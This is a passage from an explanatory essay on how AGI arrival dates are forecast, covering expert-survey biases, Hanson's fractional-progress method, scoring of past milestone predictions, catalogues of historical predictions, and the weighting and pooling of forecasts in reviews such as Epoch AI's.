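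Later surveys of conference authors largely avoid that problem, but most people invited don't reply, and in 2023, 85% didn't. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

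Such imbalances distort the result only if the missing people hold different views. Respondents' citation counts and years in the field made no significant difference to when they expected HLMI, but those who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2016, the gap between respondents who studied in Asia and those who studied in North America was 44 years.

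The size of the resulting error is easy to estimate. About 39% of the 2023 respondents had studied in Asia. At 84% of the average response rate, their share of the people invited would have been about 46%. Restoring those seven points would move the combined date earlier by 7% of 11 years, which is less than a year. (This treats people who studied in Asia and people who work there as the same group.)

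Nobody can run the same check on opinions, because the views of people who didn't reply are unknown. AI Impacts tried to keep opinions from influencing who took part by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paying each respondent $50, after a trial in which payment clearly raised the response rate. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey.

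### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

But that 7.6% also means that over nine in ten of the experts were estimating a date they had not thought about a great deal. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill, and they cite evidence that specialists often forecast poorly in their own subjects. AI researchers know what current methods can do, but the date of AGI also depends on investment, chip supply, regulation and war, about which they may know no more than laypeople.

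The gap between AI experts' timelines and those of people with a proven forecasting record has not been stable, though it should be if the experts' only problem were a lack of forecasting skill. In XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel, the superforecasters' forecast was three years earlier than the experts'. The groups and definitions changed between the two exercises, so the reversal may mean little, but it gives no reason to think that AI experts are consistently too early or too late by the standards of good forecasters.

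### Hanson's alternative

Robin Hanson distrusts researchers who say that human-level AI is 50 years away. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that they give other dates when the question changes, for instance to when most people will lose their jobs, and that people are overconfident about things that are abstract and far off. His question about the past 20 years in an expert's own subfield relies on what the expert has seen. If a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance to human level in T years, and continues at the same speed, the time still to go is

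T × (1 − f) / f

With T = 20 and f = 10%, that is 180 years. With f = 5%, it is 380.

In *AI Progress Estimate* (August 2012), Hanson judged that the probability-related areas he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. He then asked others with 20 years in the field. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists replies, including Melanie Mitchell's estimate of 5% for analogical reasoning.

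The method gives dates centuries away because it divides by a very small number, the amount of progress an expert reports. Small changes in that number have a large effect. An answer of 5% instead of 10% roughly doubles the estimated wait, and few people could tell those two amounts of progress apart. The method also assumes that progress is steady, so its estimate will be too late if progress speeds up.

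The projections from AI Impacts' 2016 survey are far earlier, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*:

| Respondents | Years to human level |
|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 |
| 2016 survey, on machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 32 |

Much of the difference seems to come from length of experience. Hanson asked about progress over two decades, a period that began before the deep learning boom. Most respondents to a survey of conference authors have much shorter careers, so the average rate of progress they report covers only recent, faster years. In 2016, 67% said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, compared with 44% of those who answered Hanson on this point. The answers of 2016 respondents with careers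 as long as Hanson's question required also give a projection of more than a century.

The 2023 survey repeated the exercise, and the median projection was 19 years. The median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, so a 19-year projection implies that the area had covered roughly a fifth or a quarter of the distance in that time. The projection is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly, but far from the 93 they gave for FAOL.

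Even a reliable estimate for each subfield would not give a date for AGI. Grace and colleagues point out that nobody knows what share of subfields has to reach human level first. Speech recognition is probably necessary for a machine that can do every task, but a particular learning method might not be, if another method works better. The distance to human level is also uncertain. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each problem AI solves reveals more of what human-level ability involves, so human level turns out to be further away than it seemed. Hanson's question draws on what experts know best, but it replaces their guess about the future with a guess about this distance. An expert who revises the total distance upward will report a smaller fraction covered, even after a decade of good progress.

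### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry and winning the World Series of Poker. Levermore checked these in February 2023. A milestone counted as "feasible" if a well-resourced laboratory could achieve it in less than a year, so he looked at which milestones respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey and allowed one more year for a laboratory to do the work and announce it.

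He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% chance that the right count was between 7 and 15. Respondents' probabilities implied about nine. To see how well they had judged individual milestones, he calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the milestone arrived and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

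Levermore (2023) gives the experts' score as 0.21 on AI Impacts' main website and 0.19 on its blog. Applying the rule he describes to his table of milestones gives 0.21. In the main-site version, the score worsens to 0.27 if every date is 1.5 times as far away and to 0.29 if 1.5 times as close. Levermore concludes that the experts did fairly well and that the result should make a sceptic trust them slightly more.

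The experts scored almost the same as a forecaster who gave all 32 milestones a 30% chance, which would have scored 0.215. They got the overall pace about right but had only a modest ability to tell which milestones would come first. AI met four of the eight milestones that they rated at 50% or higher, and six of the other 24. Levermore's method is partly responsible, because he rounded probabilities down. If respondents gave a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten, he counted the chance at five and a half years as 10%.

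Whether a milestone counts as met also depends on who is judging. Zhang and colleagues scored some of the same forecasts and counted two milestones met by January 2022, while respondents' answers implied about four. With so few events, the difference was not statistically significant. One of the two was beating the human benchmark on Atari games, which DeepMind's Agent57 did in 2020. Three years later, Levermore marked that milestone as not met.

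Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing. Some of the longer-term forecasts now also look too late. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition by about 2051. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a different but comparably hard contest.

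In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark performance suggests its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Most prominent benchmarks test text, mathematics and code, where the 2016 respondents also expected progress to be slower than it was, so the finding may not extend to physical work. The 2016 survey can now be tested better, because respondents gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached by the summer of 2026, compared with eight by the time Levermore scored the survey.

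### From milestones to AGI

Experts don't appear to derive their AGI dates from their milestone forecasts, so if their milestone dates are too late, it doesn't follow that AGI will come sooner than they expect. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's dates for milestones and their date for human-level AI. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, forecasts for the 32 milestones that appeared in both moved only one year earlier on average, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

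Milestones also differ from HLMI because each is a single task, which some laboratory may already be working on. HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on the hardest one, which may not be among the milestones. Someone could therefore be right about essays, poker and Python code and still be wrong by decades about HLMI.

Long time horizons are another reason to doubt expert surveys. Levermore's scoring covers forecasts over about five years, and he found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over several decades. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Until more long-range forecasts come due, nobody can tell whether an expert's estimate of "50% by 2047" is well calibrated.

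### What surveys measure well

Surveys are much better evidence about opinion than about AGI. They show, for example, that experts disagree more than they tend to think. In 2016, more than half of respondents thought their own forecast for HLMI differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, although the forecasts varied enormously. In 2023, 44% still thought so.

A larger sample doesn't reduce the disagreement between experts. The 2023 survey estimated the average forecast more precisely than the 2022 survey because nearly four times as many people answered, but individual forecasts had not converged. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. Knowing which expert to believe would therefore still leave much of the uncertainty.

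Surveys can also measure changes in opinion if the questions stay the same. If a question's framing adds ten years to the answers in both rounds, the difference between the rounds doesn't change. Among respondents who were asked for dates at fixed probabilities, the HLMI date moved about 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years. Respondents who had published in the venues added in 2023 gave HLMI dates within about three months of the other respondents' dates, so the wider pool can't explain the shift.

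The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved by about 38 years on the same measure, with an interval of 13 to 62 years. There is little doubt about the direction of the shift, but its size is very uncertain.

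## Catalogues of past predictions

People predicted when human-level AI would arrive long before anyone surveyed them. In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 computers would pass his imitation test 30% of the time. Many others have since named years in books, papers, talks and interviews. Zhang and colleagues note that AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, "of varying levels of quality". Some of the predicted dates have passed, so researchers can check those predictions, which they can't yet do for most survey answers.

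To build a catalogue, researchers search for past predictions about AGI and record who made each one, when they made it, and what they expected to arrive. They then convert each prediction to a single year and look for patterns, such as whether some kinds of people give earlier dates.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, paid for the best-known catalogue. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, including philosophical arguments that computers could never think. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 from which a date for human-level AI could be extracted.

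### From a sentence to a year

Very few of the 95 predictions came with a probability. Stuart Armstrong went through the list and gave each one a single "median" year, using these rules:

| What the source gives | Year recorded |
|---|---|
| A year with a 50% chance | That year |
| A range, such as 2030 to 2045 | The midpoint, rounded down (here 2037) |
| The views of several experts | The median expert's year |
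| Only a date for somewhat weaker AI, or for superintelligent AI | That date, without adjustment |
| An ambiguous phrase, such as "within thirty years" | A judgement call after reading the passage |

Ambiguous phrases are the hardest to code. "Within thirty years" could be treated as a range with a midpoint 15 years away or as an end date 30 years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's rules could put their predictions 50 years apart. Armstrong called some of his choices arbitrary. In the forum post *ai timeline prediction data*, he released a copy of the data without his medians and encouraged readers to produce their own.

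Recording a prediction as a single year also leaves out any uncertainty the predictor expressed. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1959 report by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. His guess assumed that it would happen within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not.

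### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions were commonly fifty years apart. When two predicted dates differ by that much, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more.

The most common prediction in Armstrong and Sotala's catalogue was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. This accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise appeared to add nothing.

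They had expected experts to do badly, because research on expert judgment finds that specialists do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and poorly at unique tasks without it. AGI has never existed, so predicting when it will arrive is a unique task on which nobody has had feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala describe the peak as only weak evidence that experts prefer dates about twenty years away. A popular explanation for the peak is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant without risking embarrassment during their career, but the data don't show researchers' motives.

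### A misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the published dataset has no column for expertise. One column records how each person arrived at the prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The entry is "expert authority" for 62 predictions and something else for the other 33, which matches the supposed numbers of experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

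"Expert authority" seems to cover both experts who gave a date without further justification and laypeople who relied on experts. An AI researcher who supported a date with an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then compared four groups that AI Impacts had sorted by occupation:

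| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, since people outside the field gave much later dates. But the numbers are tiny, and the 13% for "others" is a single prediction out of about nine.

Armstrong thought that every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. But the peak looks weaker than before. In the 2012 paper, 36% of all predictions fell within a ten-year window, while here the same share spans about fifteen years.

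Grace did not have time to repeat the original test with everyone classified correctly. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), last updated in November 2020, still describes the finding about experts as in doubt.

### A second coding

AI Impacts also edited the dataset, reducing it from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions that the same person had made within ten years. It added a few predictions that the original search had missed.

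It then recoded each statement with up to two years: the latest by which the statement implied AI was still less likely than not, and the earliest by which it implied AI was more likely than not. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first year, while "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. The medians were 2033 and 2037. Under Armstrong's rules the median was 2030, both before and after the edits, so the choice of rules matters far less than the disagreement among the predictors.

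AI Impacts found that the predicted wait for AI had hardly changed over time. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it gave until AI would arrive was only 0.13. However, all six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, so the earliest predictors were probably more optimistic than later ones. The similarity among the rest isn't very surprising, since most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

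### The Maes–Garreau claim

Another old suspicion is that people expect a technology to arrive just in time to benefit them. In 1993, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would be able to copy their minds into computers. She compared their predicted dates with the years in which they would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the two matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data.

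In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology fall within their own lifetimes. Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI would make the future unimaginable. Half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100.

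Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people predict AI at the end of their lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. In an earlier forum post, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong had found 6 out of 37 (16%). If predictions fell evenly across the 60 years around the expected death, a ten-year window would contain 17% of them, so neither result suggests much clustering.

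AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how long they predicted AI would take to arrive. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, older people would predict much shorter waits, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

Kelly's looser version is harder to test because it can be true without wishful thinking. A 40-year-old who expects AI in 25 years probably expects to live to see it, whatever their reason for choosing that date.

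AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still apply to mind uploading, which could save the predictor from death more directly than human-level AI. It also treats the result as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence AI predictions. That seems fair for the wish to escape death, but people may want AI soon for other reasons, which this test would not detect.

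### Who gets into a catalogue

A catalogue contains only people who published a date, and only those whom the searchers found. Luke Muehlhauser, who had helped commission the MIRI collection, later warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. Of the 65 predictions in the edited version, he attributes 5 to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s and 23 to people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up about 70%. (He puts the remainder at 29, which would bring the total to 75. The correct number is probably 19.)

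One of those futurists had co-founded MIRI, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that people from another community, such as machine learning, might have found quite different predictions. The collection has only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Hans Moravec.

Some of the best-known early predictions are also doubtful. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, so he may not have meant human-level AI. Muehlhauser nonetheless thinks that some early researchers expected human-level AI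 within a couple of decades.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to be published and catalogued. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more cause for concern than someone who expects it in a hundred, and so more reason to write about it. Publishers probably prefer more alarming books. People also like to state surprising views, although this favours very late dates as well as very early ones.

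Statements that AI will not arrive by some date are easy to overlook. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, but the original dataset counted only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. Other omissions are harder to avoid. If ten people write books about life in 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, while the rest may have no reason to.

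This problem particularly affects the early record. Armstrong notes that many early sceptics called AI impossible, which gave him no date to plot, and Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't discuss how soon human-level AI might arrive. Computer scientists polled in 1972 gave less optimistic answers, which suggests that the optimists who published were not typical.

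AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements to estimate the size of the bias in the statements. Across seven surveys, the survey medians ranged from two years earlier than the statements to 23 years later. AI Impacts roughly estimates that publication effects make the median statement less than a decade too early. The comparison can't measure the bias from optimists being more likely to enter the field, because that affects surveys too.

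A biased sample can still contain good forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that AI company leaders are obviously optimistic and have an interest in promoting their work, but that they have also been among the most right about recent progress, even if they expected too much.

### Expired dates and open ones

The failed predictions in a catalogue are weaker evidence than they look. Until AGI exists, every expired prediction of it is wrong, however good the forecaster, and any prediction that will turn out to be right is still open. If one person predicted in 1995 that AGI would arrive by 2005, and another predicted that it would arrive by 2045, only the first prediction has a result so far.

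The same imbalance appears in current catalogues. In *2025 in ai predictions*, jessicata scored eleven predictions about 2025, and found that eight overestimated AI progress and one underestimated it. jessicata acknowledges a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon.

Predictions marked "false" also differ in how far they missed. One prediction was that an openly available model as good as OpenAI's o3 would run on a certain amount of memory by the third quarter of 2025, and a comparable model came out in the fourth quarter. Another was that a model would score 75% on a difficult exam by the end of the year, but the best score by then was 37.2%.

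Some of the predictions still open in that list will expire soon. In 2025, Elon Musk said that digital superintelligence would arrive that year or "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026. Others are medians, which no single outcome can prove wrong. For example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

Armstrong accepts that modern experts may be right even though earlier predictions failed. But he thinks it very unlikely that well-informed people would arrive at the same spread of waiting times as predecessors who turned out to be wrong. AI Impacts considers this similarity only weak evidence that recent predictions ignore new information.

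Forecasters can keep saying that AGI is "twenty years" away without being irrational. Suppose that AGI depends on an insight that has a 3.4% chance of coming in any given year. The median wait is then 20 years, and it stays at 20 years until the insight comes. The chance of waiting 60 years without success is (1/2)³, or one in eight, so such a wait would not refute the forecast.

However, this defence works only for forecasters who admit to being very uncertain. In the example, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives within about three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 66. A forecaster who keeps predicting AGI in 20 years, give or take five, cannot use this defence after the second or third miss.

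The best argument for wide distributions is that predictors disagree hugely and get no feedback, and it holds despite the error about experts. Armstrong and Sotala call for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline prediction". When a reader of Armstrong's post proposed ignoring all the predictions as noise, others replied that people who distrust experts usually fall back on their own guess, and that the right response was to widen the range in both directions. A forecaster with a narrow range around 2045 should therefore give more probability to both the next few years and the next century.

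The catalogues give less reason to move the whole forecast later. AI Impacts' estimate of publication bias would justify a shift of less than ten years, while individual predictions differ by about a century.

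## Literature reviews that combine forecasts

A literature review can keep more of the original forecasts than a catalogue, which reduces each prediction to a single year. It collects surveys, models and personal estimates that come with probabilities and tries to make them comparable. In 2023, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a review of ten such forecasts that illustrates most of the steps. Most of its inputs are from 2022 or earlier, so its timelines are outdated, but later reviewers have had to make the same choices.

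### Choosing the forecasts

Epoch AI chose influential forecasts that had been explained in some detail and were easy to summarise as probabilities. It doesn't describe a search for them. It left out Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which was explained in less detail, and David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, which has no explicit forecast. Kokotajlo expected AGI very soon, so leaving him out probably shifted the collection slightly towards later dates. But the criteria also exclude sceptics who dispute early dates without offering their own, which has the opposite effect.

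Epoch AI then divided the forecasts into model-based and judgment-based ones. A model-based forecast is the output of an explicit calculation. A judgment-based forecast is what a person or group believes after considering everything they know, possibly including the models.

| Forecast | Kind | Chance by 2050 | 50% year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (computing power compared with the brain's) | Model | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
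| Semi-informative priors (how long AI research has gone without success) | Model | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions (past jumps in economic growth) | Model | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights (rate of major discoveries) | Model | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | Model | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **All models** | | **27%** | **2089** | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | Judgment | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
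| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | Judgment | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model | Judgment | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Judgment | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Judgment | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **All judgments** | | **57%** | **2045** | |

### Making them comparable

Epoch AI's literature review combines forecasts of different events. Some are forecasts of transformative AI (TAI), while respondents to the AI Impacts survey forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and Samotsvety's members forecast a machine that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. Ideally, a reviewer would convert every forecast to the same event. Epoch AI didn't attempt this, and advises readers to take the combined dates with extra caution.

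Differences between forecast targets can matter a great deal. The people whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed in 2018 expected a 23-year gap between a single system that can do 90% of paid tasks and one that can do 99%. A reviewer who wants to convert one target to another needs an estimate of the delay between them, preferably from people who have forecast both, but most forecasters give a date for only one.

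The probabilities are easier to put into a common format. Some sources give the chance that AGI arrives by a given year, and others give the year by which that chance reaches a given level. Epoch AI filled the gaps by fitting a gamma distribution to the points each source provided, as AI Impacts does for the answers to its surveys.

Fitting a curve to only a few points can give strange results. Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the last two points and ignored the first. The curve reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% by 2030. That is consistent with "more than 10% by 2036", but somebody who believed it would be unlikely to put it that way. The curve rises so early because a gamma curve that reaches 50% by 2060 and only about two-thirds by 2100 must climb fastest at the beginning.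 Epoch AI warns that this curve probably misses important aspects of what Karnofsky believes.

The far end of a fitted curve can be just as unreliable. In Epoch AI's table, the 2022 AI Impacts survey reaches a 90% probability in 2148, while AI Impacts' own combined forecast reaches it in 2288. A single smooth curve probably can't reproduce the long tail that comes from averaging hundreds of individual curves.

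Even a single survey can be cited with different dates. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours reports that AI Impacts' respondents gave a 20% chance that AI could automate all occupations by 2079. A reanalysis of expert surveys, *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, finds that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048. A reviewer who copies a headline figure also adopts its source's method of combining respondents' answers.

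### Weights

Eight Epoch AI staff members gave each forecast a weight. For forecasts from models, they judged how likely the assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. For forecasts based on judgment, they considered how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI scaled each person's weights to add up to one, then averaged the weights across the eight staff members.

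Publishing the individual weights was unusually helpful, because it lets readers see how much the staff disagreed. One person gave the biological anchors model 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%. Applying each person's weights to the chances in the table gives quite different forecasts:

| Whose weights | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer most favourable to biological anchors | 41% | 69% |
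| The reviewer least favourable to it | 16% | 33% |

Two reviewers at the same organisation read the same five models but weighted them differently. AGI or TAI is more likely than not this century under one reviewer's weights, but not under the other's.

The staff gave the AI Impacts survey the lowest weight of the five judgment-based forecasts, even though it drew on far more people than any other source in the review.

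### Two ways to pool

After choosing the weights, a reviewer needs a rule for combining the probabilities, which is known as pooling. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI by a certain year at 2%, 20% and 60%, and a reviewer trusts them equally. The simplest rule is to average the probabilities:

(2% + 20% + 60%) / 3 = 27%

The main alternative uses odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so the three forecasts become 0.0204, 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

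(0.0204 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/3) = 0.197

Converting this back to a probability gives 0.197 / 1.197, or about 16%.

The rule uses odds because geometric means of the probabilities themselves may not add up to 100%. For these three forecasts, they would give AGI a 13% chance of arriving by that year and a 68% chance of not arriving, a total of 81%. With odds, the two chances always add up to 100%.

The two rules differ most when one forecast is extreme:

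| Lowest of the three forecasts | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27.3% | 16.5% |
| 0.02% | 26.7% | 4.0% |
| 0% | 26.7% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean of a group's forecasts barely changes if one forecaster answers 0.02% instead of 2%. The geometric mean of the odds is much more sensitive to that hundredfold difference, and a single answer of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, even if everyone else gives a higher probability. Few people have good reason to be that certain about AGI, so a reviewer who uses odds has to decide how to handle answers of 0% and 100%.

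### When each rule makes sense

Averaging is exactly right if one of the forecasts is correct and the reviewer doesn't know which. If three models rest on incompatible assumptions, and each has a one-in-three chance of being the true one, then the chance of AGI is the average of what they predict. Epoch AI gives this reason for averaging its models:

P(TAI) = P(model 1's assumptions) × P(TAI if they hold) + P(model 2's assumptions) × P(TAI if they hold) + …

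The formula requires exactly one set of assumptions to be true, which doesn't fit the five models very well. All of them could be wrong, and the weights don't allow for that. The whole brain emulation model fits especially poorly because it estimates when people could copy a brain, and TAI might arrive long before then by another route. Epoch AI suggests treating its estimate as a limit on how late TAI could come if other methods fail.

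Judgment-based forecasts are different, since each already takes several possibilities into account. Epoch AI combined them by taking the geometric mean of their odds. One argument for this method is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose all three forecasters in the example learn something that triples their odds. Their forecasts rise to about 6%, 43% and 82%, and pooling these gives 37%. Pooling the old forecasts and then tripling the odds also gives 37%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 43% if the update comes first and 53% if the pooling comes first.

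*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. In its example, two experts put the chance of something at 1% and 10%, and a person who knows nothing about the subject or which expert to trust has to combine the two forecasts. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the person believes one expert is right but can't tell which, only 5.5% reflects that belief. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a forecast is. Someone who sees forecasts as rival theories should average the probabilities, while someone who sees them as separate readings of the evidence has reason to use the geometric mean of the odds.

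Track records don't settle which method of combining AGI forecasts is best. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) describes the equal-weight average as the most popular rule and quotes a 1993 finding that it seems to do as well as more elaborate methods, or better. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes pooling by odds, followed by an adjustment called extremizing, as the state of the art. Such comparisons depend on questions whose answers are known, and no AGI forecast has had a known answer.

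Extremizing means moving the pooled forecast further from the starting point. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains it with two experts who both begin at 50% and, after seeing some evidence, both say 67%. If they saw the same evidence, the combined forecast should be 67%. If they saw different evidence, each piece doubled the odds, so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Neither pooling rule can produce 80%, because both always give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts.

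Extremizing is less justified the more the experts' information overlaps. AGI forecasters mostly look at the same models, benchmarks and arguments, so a reviewer has little reason to extremize their forecasts.

### How much the rule changed

Epoch AI says its combined model forecast is sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling rule. For the years in its table, the pooling rule seems to matter less than Epoch AI suggests. Using its published weights and rounded figures, averaging gives a 29% chance by 2050 and the geometric mean of odds gives 24%. That is a difference of 5 points, compared with 25 points for the choice between the two reviewers in the earlier table. Epoch AI's own figure is 27%, probably because it averaged the fitted curves. The pooling rule may matter more for very late dates, where the models disagree most. The averaged forecast doesn't reach 90% until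 3022.

For the judgments, both pooling rules give 57% by 2050. So the 44-year gap between the combined medians, 2089 and 2045, comes from the forecasts and not from using different pooling rules.

Epoch AI thinks the dates in the second group are earlier because forecasters use information or reasoning that none of the models includes. It thinks most of these forecasters were extrapolating from recent progress in machine learning. They may also have influenced one another, but the pooled number can't be used to tell how much.

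### Three later reviews

None of the better-known later reviews pooled its forecasts in this way. A 2024 review by a researcher at Convergence Analysis, which studies scenarios for advanced AI, collected surveys, platform forecasts, individual predictions and models. The researcher started with sources that colleagues suggested and added more while writing. The review kept each source's own definition and didn't fill in missing probabilities. This avoids the problems with fitted curves, but it means readers can't directly compare the numbers.

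Most of the median forecasts in the review were 10 to 40 years away. The review concluded that nobody should rely on any single date, but that enough people expected transformative AI (TAI) soon to justify preparing for it. It gave little weight to the survey answers on full automation of labor (FAOL), partly because respondents may have misread the question. The low weight may be justified, but those answers were among the latest dates in the collection, and a reviewer who chooses weights after seeing the forecasts can easily change the overall result.

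80,000 Hours compared five groups by the year in which each gives AGI a 25% chance:

| Group | Forecast made | 25% year |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 |
| Superforecasters in the XPT tournament | 2022 | 2047 |

The review lists each group's strengths and weaknesses but doesn't assign numerical weights. It puts "some weight on all the groups" and concludes that expert opinion neither rules in nor rules out AGI before 2030. The review argues that if 30% of experts said an aeroplane was going to explode, it would be foolish to do nothing just because the experts disagreed. This is a good reason to take early dates seriously when making decisions, but it doesn't help estimate how likely they are.

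The comparison also mixes forecasts made up to three years apart, during a period when opinion was changing quickly. 80,000 Hours says Samotsvety used the same four-part definition of AGI as Metaculus, but Epoch AI quotes the Turing-test wording for what appears to be the same forecast, a 28% chance by 2030. Epoch AI is probably right, since it quotes the wording.

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise against treating forecasts as independent data points to average. They sort experts by their view of how AI will develop, such as those who think larger versions of current systems will be enough and those who expect to need new methods. They also rate how robust different kinds of evidence are, giving a high rating to growth in computing power and the general movement of forecasts toward earlier dates, and a low rating to specific predicted years. They advise governments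 to prepare for a range of outcomes.

| Review | How it chose sources | How it combined them | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Influential, explained, easy to express as probabilities | Weights and two pooling rules | Median of 2089 from models and 2045 from judgments |
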